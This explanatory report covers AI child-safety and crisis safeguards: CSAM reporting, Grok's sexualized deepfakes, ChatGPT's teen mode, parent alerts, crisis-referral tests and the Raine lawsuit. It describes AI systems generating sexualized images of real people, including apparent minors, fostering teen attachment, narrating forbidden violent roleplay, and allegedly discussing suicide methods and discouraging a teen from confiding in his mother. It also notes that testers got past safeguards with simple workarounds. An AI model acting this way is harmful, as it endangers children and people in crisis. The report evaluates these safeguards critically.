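OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That was 69 percent more than the 75,027 it made in the first half of 2025, but as with Anthropic's bans, the rise doesn't show how much abuse grew. The number of reports also isn't the number of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same person or file and sends NCMEC follow-up reports on the worst cases. Runway, a video-generation company, made 516 reports in all of 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

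NCMEC's national figures for AI were even easier to misread. The center counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but that increase doesn't show an equal rise in AI-made abuse. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* explains that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing investigators could use. NCMEC's *Generative AI* now puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000. Of those, just over 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 involved attempts to generate it.

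Stanford CIS, an internet law center, blames the reporting form for the ambiguity of the reports. A company could tick only one box for AI, whether it had found an old image in training data, caught someone making a new one, or received a text request. The center wants NCMEC to redesign the form, because other companies' reports would remain just as ambiguous even if Amazon improved its own.

### Testing for something it is illegal to make

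OpenAI says that red-teaming a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States because the law prohibits both possessing and creating it. A company can still measure how well a classifier recognizes abuse if it works with an organization that lawfully holds the images. OpenAI did this with NCMEC, using restricted data from past cases. Testing a generator is harder, because a successful attack would create an illegal image. Developers can test related behavior, such as whether a model will make prohibited sexual images of adults, but they must then guess how well the results apply to CSAM.

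A New York bill that OpenAI supports, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, would protect companies doing responsible work to detect and prevent AI-generated abuse imagery. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized developers and child protection organizations test whether models can produce CSAM. Limiting the exemption to authorized groups matters because a looser one could give offenders an excuse for having the material.

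OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, released in April 2026, asks US states to make clear that their CSAM laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images. That would help prosecutors, but it would also make more of the output from model testing illegal, so states that broaden the definition will have a greater need for a testing exemption.

### Grok and the decision to allow undressing

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Users could give it a photo of a real person and ask for a sexualized version, and the @grok account could post the result publicly. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that people had used the account since the summer of 2025 to make sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, including some of children.

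The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made and posted about three million sexualized images on X between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026, or about 190 a minute. It estimated that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* (Willis, 2026) reports that nearly 30 percent of the images of children were still visible in posts a week or more after the group identified them. Some that X had marked as removed could still be opened through separate web addresses.

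Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't directly contradict the estimate, because an image can be sexualized without showing nudity, and not all three million images were illegal.

X first limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. Payment details make users easier to trace, but subscribers could still make the images. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the paywall "a business model that puts profits ahead of kids' safety". In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualized images, even when they told the chatbot that the people shown had not consented.

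Better detection would not have made up for the decision to offer this feature. Hash matching was little use because the images were new. A classifier that caught 90 percent of the 23,000 images that appeared to show children would still have missed 2,300. Detecting abuse of adults is even harder, because software can't determine from a picture whether the person in it consented. A company that allows sexual images of real people has to establish the age and consent of everyone shown, rather than only detect nudity as it would under a full ban. Refusing to sexualize photos of real people avoids most of this work, though it also blocks a few harmless uses, such as seeing how a swimsuit might look.

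### Regulators and the November lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations. In the United States, 35 attorneys general from both parties demanded safeguards, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23, 2026. By then X and xAI were part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The states argue that the companies promoted Grok and X as safe while leaving out obvious protections. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the company considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug" and promoted them as "spicy mode" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia seeks up to $2,500 per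 violation under its consumer protection law (Blair and Lewis, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). Oregon also wants the company to give up any profits from the tool (Nanguneri, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*, 2026).

These remain allegations. By focusing on the companies' own promises and design choices, the states may avoid some of the dispute over whether Section 230 protects chatbot output. Taking the profits would also target the decision to offer the feature more directly than an order to delete images would.

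### Removal within 48 hours

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It bans knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and makes doing so a crime. It also gave platforms that host users' content until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

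The rule took effect four months after the surge on X. It would have helped some of those victims, but only after they found the images and asked for their removal. A fake picture of someone in a bikini may not count as intimate under the law. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that people could use false requests to censor lawful material, since 48 hours leaves a platform little time to check a claim.

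Hash matching helps platforms meet the duty to remove copies, because they can compare other images with the reported one. But if someone uses the same photo to generate a slightly different fake, it may not count as an identical copy, and the victim may have to find and report the new fake too.

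## How are children and teenagers protected?

A 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, found that two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot and 40 percent mentioned ChatGPT. Some of those children are probably too young for ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. The figures appear in the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment that rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

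OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to teenagers mainly as a study aid, but some teenagers also turn to chatbots for company. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a third of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. The share among teenage ChatGPT users could be quite different, since ChatGPT is a general-purpose product.

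### Working out who is a minor

The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask. OpenAI asks at sign-up but never required the Institute's testers to prove their answers. Asking collects almost no extra data, but a 12-year-old can claim to be 19.

Age prediction is meant to identify minors who have given a false age. OpenAI (2025) described plans for such a system, and in January 2026 the company said it would automatically give suspected minors an under-18 version of ChatGPT. The system's inputs are the stated age, the account's age, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI therefore has to analyze adults' habits to find the minors. The system will also make mistakes. For example, it could mistake a teacher, a parent or an adult returning to school for a minor because they ask about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon.

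An identity check is usually more accurate than an age estimate, but more intrusive. Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers can leave the teen version by verifying their age through an outside company. They have to give that company personal information to correct OpenAI's error, and those without suitable documents may be unable to leave.

Linking a teenager's account to a parent's gives the parent some control, but both have to agree to the link, and the teenager can end it at any time. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point to social media, where parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

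Another option is to record a child's age on the device. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would switch it on once in the settings of a phone or computer, which would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would have no new documents to store. But because the flag would be optional, it would not protect a child whose parents never set it, or who borrows a friend's phone without it.

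### How many adults end up in the teen version?

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10 percent of them minors, and restricts the accounts of users it predicts are minors. Its age prediction identifies 90 percent of the minors and mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. The chatbot restricts 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also restricts 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 restricted accounts belong to adults.

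The company can identify more minors by acting on weaker evidence. If it identifies 97 percent of them and mistakes 12 percent of adults for minors, it misses only 3,000 minors but restricts 108,000 adults, who then outnumber the minors in the teen version.

When some minors give their real age at sign-up, adults make up a larger share of the accounts that age prediction moves. If 70,000 of the 100,000 minors do this, the system has only 30,000 left to find. At the original error rates, it finds 27,000 of them and still mistakes 45,000 adults for minors, so more than 60 percent of the accounts it moves belong to adults. Any of those adults might complain, which gives a company a reason to wait for strong evidence before moving an account.

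OpenAI does seem to wait before moving an account to the teen version of ChatGPT. The Institute's testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then wrote as young teenagers for seven days. In about 1,000 prompts, they discussed middle school, puberty, summer camps and needing a parent's permission, and they stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts.

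According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. The test lasted seven days, so it can't establish what would have happened on the fourteenth, but it shows that a child can tell ChatGPT "I'm 13" and spend at least a week in an adult account, where the Institute saw no sign of extra safeguards. OpenAI has good reason not to act on a single statement, since an adult might type the same words while writing a story, but the testers also supplied a week of other clues.

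### What changes for a teenager

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, for users aged 13 to 17. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) describes a global rollout on free and paid personal plans, with the full rollout in Australia due in September. Teenagers get the same chatbot with different settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company applies these automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system classifies as a minor.

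The under-18 section of the Model Spec sets rules for how ChatGPT behaves with teenagers. ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, do nothing to make the user emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It should take extra care not to be the first to call itself the user's friend. It must not engage in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when the content is not graphic, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

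ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of finished answers, and reminders encourage teenagers to take breaks. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode, and Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. The parent can also control voice, image generation, saved memories and whether OpenAI trains on the chats.

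Parents cannot read their teenager's chats. This protects a teenager who wants to ask about sexuality or trouble at home, but it leaves parents dependent on OpenAI's alerts. OpenAI can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's by email, text message or phone notification when its systems flag a high-risk situation. The alerts already covered suicide, self-harm and violence when OpenAI announced in August that it was adding eating disorders. The eating disorder alerts started on September 10.

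### Crisis replies before and after the launch

The Institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the teen version launched. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, on accounts that mostly belonged to fictional 13- to 17-year-olds.

For the mental health test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. A crisis resource could be a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. Testers submitted the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

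| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that: | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

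The Institute's main finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74 percent referral rate. That rate barely changed after the launch, falling from 77 percent. The difference is about six prompts, which could be due to chance because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 prompts, so chance is a less likely explanation for that drop.

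Results for some topics changed far more than the average. After the launch, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent for prompts about depression and from 64 to 32 percent for psychosis, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use. Replies about eating disorders never named a hotline in either round, though more of them offered some kind of resource after the launch.

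In replies about suicide and self-harm, hotline referrals fell from 88 to 77 percent, while the share with any resource stayed at 88 percent. About one reply in eight therefore gave a teenager in serious danger no hotline, professional or medical resource. The Institute expects at least 95 percent for the harms it considers most severe, and ChatGPT fell below that for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

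A reply without a referral could still help, since 94 percent of replies after the launch urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. If ChatGPT referred everyone, teenagers might see hotline numbers so often that they stopped noticing them. It offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was necessary.

ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. The share of replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question, often a check on the teenager's immediate safety, fell from nearly all to 13 percent. Replies became about half as long, which should help a frightened reader, but on a matched set of prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. In one conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget them. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its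 memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult.

The Institute's clinical reviewers found much of ChatGPT's crisis advice sound, and some of it better than before the launch. ChatGPT generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. It turned down every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty generally suited the user's age.

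The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. The testers used only accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area and left out voice conversations, image generation and group chats. The Institute also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

OpenAI told Fried that the testing does not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. It says that in its own, larger data, more hotline information reached under-18 users during the same period. Both findings could be true, because if more teenagers used ChatGPT or raised these subjects when school resumed, the total number of hotline messages could rise while the share of crises that prompted one fell. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing that share. Chakarian (2026), in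 *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, notes that the company has released a first report on teen use.

### Why did parents get no alert?

The Institute also tested how serious a conversation had to become before OpenAI alerted a parent. It created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent. Testers played four teenagers, of whom one was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the teenagers disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but no alerts arrived in that time or later.

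Two accounts in the longer mental health tests did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers entered 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource on one account, and the linked parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after it. After the launch, 251 such prompts on another account also led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. That is an improvement on 2025, when Common Sense Media found that alerts frequently took more than 24 hours.

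A parent doesn't need a separate warning about every message, so two alerts for 251 prompts is less bad than it sounds. But the alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more followed as the testers kept raising the same subjects, so a parent might reasonably conclude that the danger had passed.

The Institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a plan for suicide without triggering an alert.

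OpenAI gave the Institute a simpler explanation, that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. It has since added this requirement to its help pages. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but did not publish the number in each group.

The delay can't explain missing alerts on accounts that had been linked for longer, so the alerts failed at least some of the time, though it's hard to judge how often without those numbers. The evidence for the Institute's theory that the system needs weeks of history is also weak. One of the alerts after the launch is dated August 28, only three days after that round of testing began, which doesn't fit the theory unless testers had used the account earlier. A better test would link new accounts, leave them unused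 for several days, and then begin the same conversations.

The distinction matters because a three-hour wait makes little difference to parents who linked their accounts months ago, but a system that ignores a first disclosure would fail many of the teenagers it should protect. The Institute notes that some mental health apps for teenagers called a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps are built for this purpose and serve far fewer people, so their makers can tolerate more false alarms than OpenAI can.

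Faster alerts would not make every teenager safer. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. Someone in her position needs a hotline or another adult, so the missing referrals are more serious.

### A chatbot that still sounds like a friend

OpenAI's rule against implying feelings had little visible effect. Before and after the launch, the Institute used accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old to run 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, and most of the replies were functionally identical. ChatGPT said it had a favorite color, described what it was "into", and agreed to talk all night, though it noted that sleep is important. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester used ChatGPT, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

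ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself. Before the tests began, Torney and Radesky had pointed out a conflict in the product's design, which forbids the chatbot to imply that it has feelings but lets teenagers make its style warmer and more enthusiastic. A warm style could affect a lonely teenager even if ChatGPT never claims to be a person.

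The safeguards also failed to block some roleplay. ChatGPT twice set a limit on a violent scene and then narrated the scene in the first person, which the Spec forbids. It rejected open declarations of romance but sometimes played along when a tester wrote as though they and ChatGPT were already a couple. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two reminders to take a break, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none.

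The homework features were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in every one of 80 runs, up from about 80 percent of runs before the launch, though it showed a reminder about Study Mode in 91 percent of them. Even in Study Mode, teenagers often saw a button marked "Show me the answer", and they could leave the mode during the Study Hours a parent had set. OpenAI says it deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. That flexibility is defensible for a 17-year-old, but parents who see a schedule in their controls are likely to assume that ChatGPT will enforce it.

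### The "Safety Not Found" report

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that counted Grok's sexualized images, published a test titled *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers posed as children and judged 41 percent of ChatGPT's responses harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). When they used simple ways around the safeguards, the figure rose to 82 percent. The group reports that ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. OpenAI failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

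The results on harmful content seem to contradict the Institute's finding that ChatGPT generally did not help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The choice of prompts could explain much of the difference. A psychiatrist's list of things a distressed teenager might write includes many messages that a chatbot can answer safely, while a campaign group looking for failures may concentrate on requests likely to produce them. The 41 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary teenager would see. A determined teenager might still get past the safeguards, though, and writing a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old would be a serious failure even if it happened rarely.

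A year earlier, the same group tested ChatGPT, also with simulated 13-year-olds, and classed 53 percent of 1,200 responses as harmful (CCDH, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 2025). The drop to 41 percent may reflect progress, but only if the researchers used similar prompts and the same definition of harm in both tests.

Both 2026 tests found that parents seldom receive alerts. If CCDH's researchers also began testing soon after linking their accounts, the three-hour delay could have affected both results.

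### Other companies' rules

Companies disagree about whether minors should use their chatbots. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with its characters. Anthropic limited its Claude app to adults, while Google let teenagers use Gemini with added content restrictions.

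In January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters but leave its general assistant available to them. TechRepublic reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those covering AI chatbots.

### Should chatbots exclude minors?

The Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that the safeguards work, and to treat all users as underage unless they are verified as adults. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) also argues for an adults-only ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes the problems. Their strongest argument is that unreliable protections can be worse than none if they lead parents to relax. Tom Siegel, who heads the Institute, told Fried that the August announcement could still become "industry-leading"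 but that the engineering lagged behind the marketing.

Ambrose argues that bans cut young people off from useful tools without addressing specific dangers, and prefers parental controls, better research and targeted rules, including some for conversations about suicide. A Miami math teacher whom OpenAI quotes in its announcement points out that many students have nobody at home who can help when they get stuck. Those students would lose much more from a ban than a teenager with an involved parent and a private tutor.

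Excluded teenagers might also move to a less careful product. In late 2025, CCDH researchers working with CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tested ten popular chatbots. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A perfectly enforced age limit at Anthropic would have kept real 13-year-olds away from the chatbot that did best. The study covers only violence, so it doesn't show how the products compare on self-harm or emotional dependence, but it suggests that a teenager who switches chatbots could end up with much weaker protection.

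A ban also relies on the same age detection as a teen version, and it gives minors a stronger reason to lie. In the earlier illustration, 70,000 minors gave their real age and 30,000 did not. Suppose a ban leads 20,000 of the honest ones to sign up again as adults. If age prediction catches 90 percent of the minors with false ages, 5,000 of them use the adult version undetected, up from 3,000. If it catches only half, 25,000 go undetected, up from 15,000. These teenagers lose the gentler rules and any chance of an alert to their parents. The other 50,000 honest minors stay away, and whether they are better off depends on what they do instead.

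Verifying every user, as the Institute recommends, would close much of this gap. But ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this would require identity checks for a very large number of adults.

The case for excluding minors is much stronger for companion chatbots than for general assistants. Long, intimate conversation is the main purpose of a companion, so a company can't remove the risk of dependence without removing most of the product. A minor who loses access also loses little help with schoolwork. With a general assistant, the company can restrict the risky parts and keep the rest. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as a friend, make referrals more consistent and test its alerts on accounts that have been linked for days, while still letting students use it for schoolwork.

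## How are people in a mental health crisis protected?

Adults use ChatGPT and Claude without parental controls, so the company has to notice from the conversation when one of them is in trouble. The gravest danger is suicide. Companies also look for delusions (false beliefs that persist against the evidence), mania (a state of extreme energy and impaired judgment), and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

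### From a warning sign to a human being

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has lost his job. Forty messages later he writes that his family would be better off without him. The next day, in a new chat, he asks how quickly life insurance pays out. After his earlier messages, this question is a warning sign of suicide, although on its own it could have come from an insurance broker.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user said earlier in the conversation. For context from separate chats, it relies on safety summaries, which are notes written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably misstate what the user said.

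OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of how ChatGPT replies once it detects a risk. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, takes his fear seriously, offers exercises to reduce panic, and suggests a doctor, friend or crisis line. OpenAI also moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model if it begins on another one.

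Claude.ai uses a classifier to display a banner when someone may be suicidal. The banner offers a chat with a trained person, a phone line or local resources from ThroughLine's network, which covers more than 170 countries. Because the classifier is separate from Claude, the banner can appear even when Claude's reply is poor. Anthropic explains in its protocol for these cases that the banner also appears for fiction centered on suicide and for users who want to help someone else. A novelist may find the banner irrelevant, but it does little harm when it isn't needed.

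OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat.

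The warning gives users a chance to reach out first, but it could also lead some to stop confiding in ChatGPT or to remove the contact, which they can do at any time. The feature doesn't help people who never set it up or have nobody to name.

AI companies mostly leave it to users to call emergency services. ChatGPT encourages users to call when appropriate, but OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. When Anthropic receives an outside report that a user is in danger, its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but its internal protocol does not commit it to any particular action.

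### How many users are in distress?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of distress appear in ChatGPT. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, the figure its chief executive had recently reported, according to the internet ethicist Irina Raicu.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
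| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then estimated how much of its traffic fit them. The company warns that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15 percent. The estimates also leave out suicidal users who don't tell ChatGPT.

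Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates, and the company's May account of safety summaries gave none either. If the 2025 rate still holds, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Only OpenAI could check whether the rate has changed.

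### How much did the replies improve?

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors worked on the October 2025 update. They wrote ideal answers, analyzed ChatGPT's replies and rated the safety of different models. OpenAI reported improvements on three measures:

| | Drop in bad replies in real traffic | Drop in bad replies as rated by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
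|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional dependence | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

A "bad" reply here is one that did not fully match what OpenAI wanted, so it was not necessarily dangerous. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the GPT-5 of two months earlier.

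OpenAI did not publish how often replies to suicidal users fell short in real traffic before the drop. A 65 percent reduction would leave 3.5 percent of those replies falling short if the starting rate was 10 percent, and 14 percent if it was 40 percent. The automated scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, and they measure how closely replies follow the same guides that OpenAI used to teach the model.

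The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, since people with clinical training read more than 1,800 replies. But they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

### Why long conversations are harder

Anthropic tests Claude on single messages and on whole conversations. For the conversations, its experts write a description of a user, including what the person wants and how they will try to get it. Another Claude model plays that user, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic published these results on suicide and self-harm with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026:

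| Model | Single risky messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, with Claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

Test results look nearly perfect for single messages but are worse for whole conversations, partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gives a bad reply to 0.7 percent of messages would, if its mistakes were independent, make at least one in about 30 percent of 50-message conversations. The conversation test also has more criteria. In a similar test the year before, Anthropic checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so some failures are probably clumsy rather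 than dangerous.

But one indulgent answer in a conversation makes the next more likely, because a chatbot rereads the whole exchange before each reply and tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Users can also reframe a question, for example as research for a story. Single-message tests can catch a bad answer to the reframed question but miss a model that refuses at first and gives in an hour later.

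In late 2025 Anthropic measured how well its models could recover when a conversation had started badly. It took real conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, which users had shared as feedback, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Many of the earlier replies came from older models that had handled the situation badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 percent and the older Opus 4.1 36 percent.

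Progress since then has been uneven. Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent on the ordinary conversation test without a system prompt, though this isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 60 percent because Anthropic has since changed its tests. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported regressions on suicide and self-harm in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had largely addressed through Claude.ai's system prompt. Critics cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the company had disclosed safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

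The API doesn't include that prompt, so a wellness app built on Claude without similar instructions may get results closer to those in the middle column. Anthropic runs these tests without its production filters, so results in actual use could be better, but the company urges API developers to add their own safeguards.

OpenAI's figures on long conversations are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 it reported more than 95 percent reliability on a set of difficult ones. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide had improved by a further 50 percent. A score of 95 percent can't rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI didn't publish a starting score for that test.

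### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a farewell letter. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources but kept answering when he asked further questions.

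The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory included his age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". Yet the software gave the last photograph he sent, which was directly related to his plan, a self-harm risk of 0 percent, according to the allegations Courthouse News reported.

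Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

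Both accounts could be largely accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and safeguards most need to work for people with a long history of suicidal thoughts. If the family's figures are right, the software missed the final image but had flagged danger many times before, and nobody acted on the flags. Those figures include 23 flags with at least 90 percent confidence, so even a rule that ignored all the others could have sent the account to a reviewer.

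Such a rule would be expensive to apply to everyone. If OpenAI's reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the reviews would take 200,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 5,000 people. A company could reduce the work by reviewing only accounts where the flags are frequent and increasing, as they allegedly were here.

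In October 2025, the family's lawyers added an allegation that OpenAI twice removed suicide safeguards before Adam's death to increase engagement, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint. If a court accepted this, the case would concern a deliberate choice as well as a failure of detection.

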